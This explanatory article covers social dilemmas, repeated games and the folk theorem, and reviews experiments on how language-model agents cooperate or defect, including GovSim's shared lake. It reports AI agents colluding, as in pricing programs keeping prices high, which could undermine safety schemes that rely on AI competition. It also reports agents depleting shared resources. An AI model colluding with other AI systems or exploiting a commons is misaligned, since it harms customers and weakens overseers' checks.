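# Collective-action dilemmas and the folk theorem in populations of AI agents

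## What are a collective-action dilemma, a repeated game and the folk theorem?

In a collective-action dilemma, or social dilemma, each member of a group does better by not contributing, but everyone is worse off if nobody contributes. Overfishing is a familiar example. The same dilemma can arise among AI agents, software systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, when several of them draw on a shared resource. Researchers usually analyse these dilemmas with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

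*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small collective-action dilemma. Five agents, which produce images, text, video, code and speech, share a server that offers 20 teraflops of computing power per round (a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second). Each agent requests between 2 and 8 teraflops. If the requests add up to 20 or less, every agent gets what it requested. If they add up to more, the server multiplies each request by (20/total)², so requesting too much wastes capacity. When all five request 8, the total is 40, the multiplier is 1/4, and each agent gets 2, whereas each would get 4 if they all requested 4.

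Now take the position of one agent. Suppose the other four request 4 each. A request for 4 brings it 4, but a request for 8 brings it about 5.6, while the others drop to about 2.8. Suppose instead that the other four request 8 each. Then a request for 4 brings only about 1.2, and a request for 8 brings 2. Every other combination works out the same way: under this formula a bigger request always gets an agent more computing power. If the agents want nothing but computing power, all five ask for 8 and end up with half of what they could have had. (The agents in the experiment also had instructions to avoid overloading the server, so the arithmetic describes the incentive they faced and not necessarily what they did.)

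Each agent in this story pursues its goal competently, and the bad result comes from the way their goals interact. For this reason, the AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems* treats reliable individual AI systems as insufficient protection against the risks of AI.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The smallest collective-action dilemma has two players with two actions each. A player cooperates by taking the action that lowers their own payoff but benefits the group, and defects by not taking it. Neither term implies a moral judgment. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the other player.

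| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), credit for discovering the dilemma usually goes to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor questions two prisoners separately. Each prisoner gains by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed.

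In each column, defecting yields more than cooperating. It yields 3 rather than 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Defecting is therefore a dominant action, one that yields more than every alternative whatever the others do. A player can find a dominant action from its own payoffs alone, without knowing what the other player wants or assuming that the other player is rational.

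A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium in this game because a player who switches to cooperation alone falls from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because a player who switches to defection alone rises from 2 to 3. Mutual defection is therefore stable, even though both players prefer mutual cooperation. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Here it would make both players better off, but neither can bring it about alone.

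The dilemma comes from the order of the four payoffs (3 above 2 above 1 above 0), not their exact size. The server payoffs have the same order. An agent gets about 5.6 if it asks for 8 while the rest hold back, 4 if all hold back, 2 if nobody does, and about 1.2 if it holds back alone.

Scarcity alone does not create this order. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models decide in each round whether to try for a resource with a fixed capacity. If the number that tried was within capacity, those that tried scored +1 and those that held back scored −1. If too many tried, the scores were reversed. An agent therefore scores better by trying when few others do and by holding back when many do, so neither action is dominant. The agents face a coordination problem, which can also end badly, but not because defecting always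 scores higher.

### Larger groups and shared stocks

The linear public goods game extends the dilemma to any number of players. Each of n agents holds one unit and either keeps it or contributes it. Every contributed unit returns an amount m to every agent, including those that kept their own. If k agents contribute in total, then

- an agent that contributed receives m × k;
- an agent that kept its unit receives 1 + m × k.

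An agent that contributes gives up 1 unit and gets m of it back, so it loses 1 − m whatever the others do. If m is below 1, keeping the unit is the dominant strategy. If all n agents contribute, each receives m × n, which is more than the 1 it would have if nobody contributed, as long as m is above 1/n. The dilemma exists when m is between 1/n and 1. If m is lower, contributing makes even the group worse off. If m is higher, each agent gains by contributing, so its interest no longer conflicts with the group's.

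With three agents and m = 1/2, the payoffs to one agent are:

| Number of others who contribute | Contribute | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

In every row, an agent gets half a unit more by keeping than by contributing. Yet all three agents get 1.5 each if they all contribute, and only 1 each if none of them does. The group's total rises by half a unit with each contribution, from 3 with no contributors to 4.5 with three. With two agents and m = 2/3, the game is the prisoner's dilemma above on a different scale, since dividing each of that game's payoffs by 3 and adding 2/3 gives the same numbers.

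The effect of group size depends on the kind of good. Some goods, such as a published software fix, can serve an extra user without leaving less for the others. In that case m stays the same as the group grows, so a contribution produces more total benefit while the contributor's net loss is unchanged. Other goods have to be divided among the members, so m falls as the group grows. If each contributed unit yields 1.5 in total, three agents get 0.5 each, but thirty agents get 0.05 each, and the contributor loses 0.95 of its unit instead of 0.5.

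"Linear" means that each contribution adds the same amount, which is often untrue outside the laboratory. A project may succeed only once enough agents have joined. An agent that knows it would provide the last contribution needed does better by contributing, so defection is no longer quite dominant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of voting, where people who know little about what other voters will do are again tempted to stay at home.

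In a commons the agents take from a shared stock instead of paying into a shared pot. The standard picture comes from Garrett Hardin's 1968 article on the "tragedy of the commons", in which herdsmen graze cattle on an open pasture. Each extra cow brings its owner the whole of the income, while all the herdsmen share the damage to the grass. Cooperation here means restraint. This looks like the public goods game turned upside down, and the temptation is of the same kind, but there are real differences:

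- The stock carries over. A fish caught today leaves no offspring, so overuse shrinks what is available in later rounds and can end the game altogether. In the public goods game each agent starts every round with a fresh unit.
- Complete restraint is not the best outcome for the group, because a pasture that nobody grazes feeds nobody.
- The reward for defecting grows as others hold back, since they leave more to take. In the linear public goods game it is always 1 − m.

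The five agents on the server are somewhere in between. They take from a common supply, but all 20 teraflops are available again each round. For an example with a true shared stock, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites GovSim, a test in which language models manage a fishing lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution.

### Repetition and the folk theorem

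So far each game has ended after one choice. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game round after round and can react to what happened before. A strategy is now a complete plan that specifies what to do after every possible history, rather than a single action. Defecting still gives a player a higher payoff within the round, but it can now lower that player's payoffs in later rounds.

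The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 2 counts as 1.8 if it comes one round from now and 1.62 if it comes two rounds from now. The discount factor can also stand for the probability that play continues after each round, in which case δ = 0.9 means the game lasts ten rounds on average. If both players instead know which round is the last, they both defect in it, because no later round remains in which to punish defection. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect from the start.

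Grim trigger, the harshest way to use the future as a threat, is the strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. Suppose both players follow it and δ is 0.9. Cooperating in every round is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + ... = 20. A player who defects now gets 3 immediately and 1 in every later round, which is worth 12, so the threat is enough to keep both players cooperating. At δ = 0.2, cooperation is worth 2.5 and defection 3.25, so the threat is too weak. John Nash described this strategy early on, in written comments on a draft of Flood's report, and noted that it forms an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

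Tit-for-tat is milder. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A player who defects once against it and then returns to cooperating gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in the next, after which cooperation resumes. The strategy became famous through the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between computer programs. Its weakness is that after one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other. Each then earns 3 and 0 alternately, an average of 1.5 instead of the 2 they would get from steady cooperation.

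Both strategies illustrate a more general result, the folk theorem (a family of theorems that game theorists knew before anyone had published them). It says that sufficiently patient players can sustain, in equilibrium, any achievable payoffs that give each player more than its minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma the minmax payoff is 1, because a player can always defect and an opponent can do nothing worse than defect in return. Steady cooperation, which gives each player 2, therefore qualifies, as do many other arrangements, including unequal ones. Permanent mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, treat repetition as an incomplete answer for AI agents because the theorem doesn't determine which of the many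 equilibria a player should aim for.

### AI agents, populations and three separate questions

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, included only systems that work with little human oversight, break a high-level goal into steps, act on the outside world through software tools, and handle new tasks. Most research on cooperation uses simpler systems, typically a large language model that reads the rules of a game and answers with a move, or a small program that adjusts its moves by trial and error. Both are AI agents in the broad sense of software that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Words like "choose" and "goal" describe what the software computes and don't imply that it has a mind.

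A population is a set of such agents whose choices affect one another's payoffs, whether five on a server or many thousands in a market. Software is easy to copy, and Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the products in their survey rely on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. A thousand agents acting for a thousand people may therefore have only a few distinct decision procedures between them, meaning the rules or habits by which an agent turns what it knows into an action. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) notes that agents built from the same model may also read a shared message in the same way. That would link choices that look independent. The games above assume separate players, and it is not obvious how far near-copies fit that assumption.

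Three questions about populations of AI agents are easy to confuse: whether a dilemma arises, whether a cooperative equilibrium exists, and whether the agents escape the dilemma. The first depends on the payoffs and on how the agents respond to them. Proving that a cooperative equilibrium exists does not settle the third, because, as Tewolde stresses in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a language model may still fail to recognise the equilibrium, select it, or carry it out correctly.

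The payoff table can't show whether escaping the dilemma is a good thing, because it covers only the players. Suppose the two players are pricing programs for rival shops, where cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting the other. The payoffs can stay the same, with 2 each for high prices and 1 each for a price war. Patient programs could then sustain the high price by the same threats that would protect a fishery, and customers would pay more. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation of this sort collusion. Collusion could also undermine some proposals for keeping AI systems safe, which, as Conitzer and Oesterheld note, rely on having the systems compete with each other.

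## How little rationality is needed to produce a dilemma?

The simplest dilemmas need hardly any rationality. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, an agent that prefers higher payoffs will defect, because defecting yields more whatever the others do. The trust game needs more rationality, since one player also has to expect the other to be rational. The traveller's dilemma needs the most, because each player has to reason through a long chain of expectations about the other's expectations. But a population can also reach mutual defection without any reasoning, as long as strategies with higher payoffs become more common.

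### The trust game and the traveller's dilemma

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a version of the trust game in which an investor has already put $1 into a business and decides whether to add another $4. The business multiplies whatever it receives by four. The owner decides, without seeing the investor's choice, whether to share the returns equally or keep them. In the table, the investor's payoff comes first.

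| | Owner shares | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor adds $4** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **Investor holds back** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Keeping is dominant for the owner, who gets 20 rather than 10 if the investor adds money and 4 rather than 2 otherwise. The investor has no dominant action. Adding money is better if the owner shares (10 against 6) and worse if the owner keeps (0 against 4). To decide to hold back, the investor has to know the owner's payoffs and expect the owner to pick the larger one. Both then get 4, instead of the 10 each would get if the investor added money and the owner shared.

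The investor doesn't have to be sure of this. If the owner shares with probability p, adding money is worth 10p and holding back is worth 4 + 2p, so holding back is better whenever p is below 1/2. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) separates two reasons for defecting: "greed", the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and "fear", the loss avoided by defecting against a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, both reasons apply to each player, and each reason is worth 1. The investor has only fear, which is justified by the owner's greed.

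The economist Kaushik Basu devised the traveller's dilemma in 1994. In Basu's story, from Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*, an airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two travellers. Each writes down a price between $2 and $100 without consulting the other. If the prices match, the airline pays both travellers that amount. If they differ, it pays both the lower price, plus $2 for the traveller who named it and minus $2 for the other. Tewolde and colleagues use a smaller version with prices from 2 to 5, which gives one traveller these payoffs:

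| Own price | Other names 2 | Other names 3 | Other names 4 | Other names 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **3** | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **4** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| **5** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

If both name 5, both get 5. But naming 4 is never worse than naming 5, and is better if the other names 4 or 5, so a traveller who wants more money has no reason to name 5. A traveller who expects the other to see this can ignore the column for 5, and then 3 is never worse than 4 and sometimes better. A traveller who expects the other to take this second step too can also ignore the column for 4, and then 2 is better than 3. Both therefore name 2 and get 2. This takes three rounds of elimination, or 98 if prices go up to 100, and each round adds another layer of belief about what the other traveller believes.

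People seldom go that far. In one experiment, 51 members of the Game Theory Society, nearly all of them professionals, played the full version against each other. Of the 45 who submitted a single price, 3 named 2 and 33 named 95 or more. Naming a high price wasn't obviously foolish, since naming 2 can never earn more than 4 and the player who won the prize averaged $85.

The size of the penalty also affects the prices people choose, although it doesn't change the chain of reasoning. Scientific American also describes an experiment at the University of Virginia, in which students named prices between 80 and 200 cents. They averaged 180 when the penalty was 5 cents and 120 when it was 80 cents. With repeated play, prices moved towards 80 when the penalty was large and towards 200 when it was small. So a long chain of reasoning gives some protection against undercutting when undercutting gains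 little, but players can lose that protection with experience when undercutting gains a lot. Six language models that Tewolde and colleagues told to maximise their own points had little protection from the start, earning 2.2 on average in the four-price version, close to the 2 that complete undercutting yields. But that version involves only three rounds of reasoning, compared with 98 in Basu's original game, so we can't infer how the models would fare in the original.

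### Defection without reasoning

Replicator dynamics is a model of selection in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. Take a large population whose members meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. A share x of them always cooperate and the rest always defect. Their average payoffs are:

- cooperators: 2x + 0(1 − x) = 2x
- defectors: 3x + 1(1 − x) = 2x + 1

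Defectors earn exactly 1 more, however many cooperators there are. The average over the whole population is x(2x) + (1 − x)(2x + 1), which simplifies to 1 + x. In the model, each strategy grows at a rate equal to its own payoff minus this average, so

dx/dt = x[2x − (1 + x)] = −x(1 − x).

This is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so the share of cooperators always falls. The ratio of cooperators to defectors, x/(1 − x), shrinks in proportion to e^(−t). If 99% cooperate at the start, the ratio is 99 to 1, and it reaches 1 to 1 at t = ln 99, or about 4.6.

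| Time | Cooperators | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1.99 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 1.90 |
| 4.6 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 6.8 | 10% | 1.10 |
| 9.2 | 1% | 1.01 |

The strategy that spreads is always the one that is earning more at the time, and yet the average payoff falls by almost half.

This derivation does not involve beliefs or preferences, so x could also be the share of deployed AI agents that run on a cooperative model. Suppose that businesses use agents to trade with one another and switch to whichever model has earned its users more. The cooperative model then loses customers, even if no agent or customer notices the dilemma.

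Tewolde and colleagues simulated such a process using the results of their six models, starting with an equal share of each. In the prisoner's dilemma, which had the same payoffs as above, five of the models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time. It averaged 0.72 points, while the others averaged between 1.06 and 1.28. After a thousand steps of selection, GPT-4o had disappeared from the population, and the average payoff had fallen from 1.10 to 1.00, which is what each player gets when everyone defects.

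The change would be slower in a real market, because customers also care about price, speed and other things. If the game accounted for only a tenth of what makes a model spread, the fall from 99% to 50% would take about 46 units of time instead of 4.6. Cooperative models would still decline unless they had some advantage outside the game, for example if customers avoided agents with a reputation for cheating.

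### Olson, Hardin and Ostrom

The classic arguments about collective action assume more rationality than this. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people with a common interest won't necessarily act on it, even if they are all rational and agree completely about the goal. Many social scientists had taken for granted that they would. In a large group, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless someone coerces them or they have a separate incentive to contribute. Olson called such incentives selective, because they depend on whether a person contributes. Social approval can be one, but mainly in groups small enough for the members to know each other.

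Trade unions were one of Olson's main examples. Higher wages benefit all the workers, including those who did not join the union, while a striker gives up their entire income until the employer settles. Olson therefore attributed the survival of large national unions mostly to compulsory membership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* identifies his argument as a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

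The herdsmen in Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) face a similar calculation. One more animal is worth nearly +1 to its owner, who bears only a fraction of the −1 from overgrazing. Taken literally, those figures almost cancel for the group, so a tragedy requires the total damage to exceed the owner's gain. If an extra animal does 3 units of damage, shared equally among ten herdsmen, its owner gains 1 and loses 0.3, while the group is 2 worse off. In general, the damage has to lie between 1 and the number of herdsmen, since above that even the owner loses. Hardin concluded that every herdsman is "locked into a system" in which adding animals always looks sensible, even though the pasture can feed only a limited number.

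In *Reflections on the Commons*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990) accepted that these models capture something important, but disputed that people are locked into the dilemmas they describe. She objected to policies that treat the models' fixed rules as fixed in life. Unlike the prisoners in the story, who can't change the district attorney's rules, people who share a fishery can often change their own.

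In Alanya, Turkey, about a hundred fishers had been competing for the best spots, sometimes violently. In the early 1970s members of the local cooperative began experimenting with a rota. Each September the fishers now draw lots for named fishing sites. Every day until January each of them moves one site to the east, and after that they move west, so all get an equal chance at the migrating fish. Cheating is hard to hide, because whoever has the right to a good site that day will be there early and defend it. The fishers have settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse.

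Ostrom did not claim that this always works. On the Georges Bank, off New England, catches of cod, flounder and haddock had dropped to a quarter of their 1960s level. The Alanya case also doesn't refute Hardin's arithmetic, since overuse still follows if the rules stay as they are. According to the National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002), the logic depends on assumptions about people's motives, the rules of use and the resource itself. Hardin later limited the claim to an "unmanaged" commons in Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Tragedy of the Commons*, and this version is much easier to defend.

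AI agents may be less able than the fishers to escape the dilemma in this way, because their designers decide what they can observe, whether they can communicate and whether they can penalise each other. The fishers also needed more than ten years of trial and error, and local officials who accepted the agreement.

### The assumptions that remain

Even if the players aren't assumed to be rational, the prisoner's dilemma still assumes that their payoffs leave out the welfare of others, that they choose separately, that they can't make enforceable agreements, and that their choices don't affect future interactions.

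The first assumption fails if an agent cares enough about the other player. Suppose it adds w times the other's payoff to its own. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is then worth 2 + 2w and defecting is worth 3. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 3w and defecting is worth 1 + w. Greed and fear both shrink from 1 to 1 − 2w, so cooperation is dominant when w is above 1/2.

In other games, a large overlap in goals may not be enough to prevent a bad outcome. Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* describes two agents that each supply part of a service, which is only as good as its worse part. Both agents care mainly about overall quality, but each gets a small bonus for supplying the worse part. Each would earn 111 at full quality but earns 11 in equilibrium, because they undercut each other as in the traveller's dilemma.

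Olson also argued that even a completely unselfish member of a large group would not contribute, because nobody would notice the difference. On his view, a farmer who cared only about other farmers would not cut production to raise their prices. This seems right only if benefits too small to notice have no value. In the public goods game with thirty agents, each contributed unit still yields 1.5 in total, so an unselfish agent that adds up the small benefits to each member would contribute.

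Whether the first assumption holds for an agent trained to be helpful depends on whom it helps. If two assistants each serve only their own user, they can face exactly the payoffs that the two users would have faced, and being good at their jobs makes them more likely to defect. If training instead gives them concern for everyone affected, or if both work for the same person, the dilemma may disappear. The experiments by Tewolde and colleagues can't show which is more common, because the agents were instructed to maximise their own points, which builds in the first assumption.

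The second assumption, that agents choose separately, is doubtful for copies of one program. If two copies are certain to act alike, they can only get 2 each or 1 each. Philosophers disagree about whether this gives either copy a reason to cooperate, but the effect of selection doesn't depend on the answer. If agents meet their own kind in a fraction r of encounters and meet at random otherwise, the defectors' advantage falls from 1 to 1 − 2r, so cooperators spread if r is above 1/2.

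Enforceable agreements can remove the dilemma. Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays that cooperator 2 units. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0. This makes cooperation the dominant action, as would any payment above 1.

A mediator can also work. This is a third party that announces in advance how it will act for players who delegate their decision to it. For example, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. On a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation, the six models in *CoopEval* averaged 0.07 without either mechanism, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts. Non-binding talk leaves defection dominant. Contracts also need an enforcer, and as Ostrom warned about herders, an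 enforcer may fail to act as promised.

The last assumption fails when the game repeats and the players can react to earlier rounds. An agent that starts each task with no record of earlier ones can't react to them unless the company running it keeps a record.

### Agents that maximise nothing stable

One could object that payoffs describe AI agents' behavior poorly. Clifton cautions that advanced AI systems may follow a complicated set of rules of thumb that no single measure of value describes well. GPT-4o behaved this way in experiments by Tewolde and colleagues. It sometimes identified an action as dominant in its written reasoning but still submitted a random mixture of actions to "stay unpredictable".

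In the prisoner's dilemma, though, a tendency to choose the action with the higher payoff is enough to do harm. Suppose every agent cooperates with probability c, for whatever reason. The average payoff is then 1 + c. An agent that lowers its own probability of cooperating by 0.1 gains 0.1, while its partner loses 0.2. If all agents drift this way, they all lose, and they lose more the further they drift. Trial-and-error learning could cause this drift, as could customers switching to the agents that earn more.

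This reply is weaker for the traveller's dilemma, where the most profitable choice depends on what the others choose. If the other players name prices in the high 90s, an agent that seeks the highest payoff names a price slightly below theirs, and it would earn far less by naming 2. The students with the 5-cent penalty even moved away from the equilibrium as they gained experience.

Selection also requires a model's average rate of cooperation to stay roughly the same over time, because that average determines what the model earns. The model can still behave erratically from one game to the next. If the average changes with every new prompt or task, past earnings are a poor predictor of future ones, and switching to last month's most profitable model won't necessarily make defection more common.

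## Do today's AI agents fall into the same dilemmas as people?

AI agents and people can face the same dilemma but behave differently. In experiments with the same rules and payoffs, some language models contribute more than people do, and others contribute almost nothing. A new model version or an added line in the prompt can change the result. Even where the averages are close, copies of one model tend to vary less than people do. It therefore helps to compare incentives, average behaviour and variation between individuals separately.

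### What people do

People in public goods experiments tend to contribute about half of what they have at first and very little by the end. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of twelve such experiments. Average contributions began between 40% and 60%, but 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the final round.

In their own experiment, 112 students played in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens per round, and each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every member. The students played ten rounds like this and ten in which they could also punish one another after seeing everyone's contributions. The first punishment point cost the punisher one token and cut the other person's earnings for the round by a tenth. The table gives average contributions out of 20.

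| | All ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout, no punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Same group throughout, punishment | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| New group each round, no punishment | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| New group each round, punishment | 11.5 | 12.3 |

A purely selfish player would never punish in the last round, because punishing lowers their own payoff and brings no later benefit. If all players were selfish and knew the others were too, the option to punish would make no difference in any round. The students punished anyway, and they punished more heavily the further someone's contribution fell below the others' average.

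Without punishment, contributions can fall even if nobody becomes more selfish. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline to the many people who are willing to contribute if others do, but want to contribute somewhat less than the others. If everyone gives 90% of the group's previous average each round, an average contribution that starts at 10 tokens is below 4 by the tenth round.

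The human baseline also depends on the set-up. *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) pooled 27 studies with 711 groups. Contributions were higher when each token returned more, when participants could communicate and when groups stayed together, and lower when participants had experience of such games. Punishment raised contributions in some experiments but not in others. In *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, contributions fell over five rounds without punishment and did not recover in the next five, when punishment was possible. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, contributions rose over 40 rounds with costly punishment, but rose only temporarily when participants could merely express disapproval.

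### Cooperation with and without reasoning

Language models of 2023 and 2024 often cooperated more than people. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and contribute about 38% of their endowment in linear public goods games, according to meta-analyses cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, cooperated in 95 of 100 single-round prisoner's dilemmas and 96 of 100 single-round public goods games in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025). The public goods game had four players, and each contributed unit returned half a unit to every player.

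Li and Shirado then had GPT-4o work through the public goods decision in steps before answering. With 15 steps, it contributed in only 33% of trials. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest", so the procedure may have added a selfish goal as well as more thinking.

Most reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, showed a similar drop. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 trials.

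| Model, and its reasoning counterpart | Prisoner's dilemma: without reasoning | With reasoning | Public goods: without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

A model that works out the payoffs and tries only to maximize its own will defect in both games. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated in more than nine out of ten trials with extended thinking, so reasoning is not enough to make a model defect. Reasoning is not necessary for defection either, since DeepSeek-V3 defected in 97 prisoner's dilemmas without it.

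Li and Shirado also mixed GPT-4o and o1 agents in groups of four for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at about 57% and fell below 50%, because GPT-4o reduced its contributions by more than o1 raised its own. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, so users who switch to the higher-earning model would spread the one that makes the group poorer, as in the replicator dynamics of the prisoner's dilemma.

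Allowing punishment changes the results somewhat. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chose between two institutions, only one of which let members reward and punish each other, and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each institution multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among them. People contributed 18.3 tokens on average in the human experiment that this design follows.

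| Model | Average contribution | Share choosing the institution with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% |

All five reasoning configurations rank at the bottom, which supports the paper's title. But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings. The high setting and o1-preview ran only once each, so the order among the reasoning models is uncertain. Still, these figures fit better with a difference in how developers trained reasoning and non-reasoning models than with the idea that more reasoning always makes a model less cooperative.

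Llama's average contributions were similar to people's, but it enforced them differently. People handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas every model gave more rewards than punishments, and Llama gave about one punishment for every 17 rewards. A reward moved one token from the giver to the receiver, while a punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the target. Free riders therefore had less reason to fear punishment among Llama agents than among people, and we can't infer from the similar averages that Llama groups would sustain cooperation equally well against a determined free rider.

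Across the studies, a model's behaviour in one game is also a poor guide to its behaviour in other settings. DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, yet it contributed over 70% of its tokens in a repeated game with sanctions. GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas, but only about half the time in *CoopEval*, where the prompt told models to maximise their own points and most other models defected almost every time. Prompts can also encourage cooperation. In *SODE*'s two-player games (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), several small reasoning models reciprocated more after a reminder to maximise their total over all rounds.

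Models released since then have not moved in a single direction. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma between 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) and 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). The models played ten rounds against the same opponent, so the 37% that people reach in one-shot games is only a loose comparison. Some changes between generations were large:

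- OpenAI's Mini models went from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini). The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.
- Google's Flash models went from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) and 56.8% (Gemini 3).
- Anthropic's two Haiku models, its cheapest, cooperated about 40% of the time, and its four larger models between 69% and 71.5%.

Affonso found that, across the whole set of models, the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability. This is not much help for choosing among OpenAI's or Google's models, because cooperation rates vary by about 50 percentage points within each company's range. A business that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini could find that its agent had stopped cooperating, even if the new model was better at everything else. The models differed much less in coordination games, where they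 scored between 0.62 and 0.85.

### A shared lake

A commons is different because agents have to work out how much they can take. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. If at least 5 tons of fish remain, the stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. Otherwise it collapses. The simulation lasts twelve months.

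Five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. Suppose one agent takes 20 in the first month while the others take 10. That leaves 40 tons, which grow back to 80, and the sustainable catch falls to 8 tons each. If everyone then takes 8, the agent that overfished gains 10 tons in the first month but loses 2 in each of the remaining eleven, or 22 in total. Overfishing this way increases an agent's total catch only if fewer than five months remain afterward. An agent that empties the lake at the start has therefore either failed to look ahead or expects the others to empty it anyway, so selfishness alone doesn't explain its choice.

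Most of the fifteen models that Piatti and colleagues tested never made a resource last the whole year. They ran each model 15 times, five each with the lake, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o lasted the full year in 8 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Smaller models such as Llama-3-8B usually exhausted the resource in the first month. Communication reduced overuse by 21%, and models that were better at forming beliefs about other agents tended to last longer. When a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the share of successful runs fell from 53% to 33%.

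Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, ran the lake scenario three times with each model. The original models they retested each passed or failed as they had before. DeepSeek-V3, which they added, lasted the full year, while GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month.

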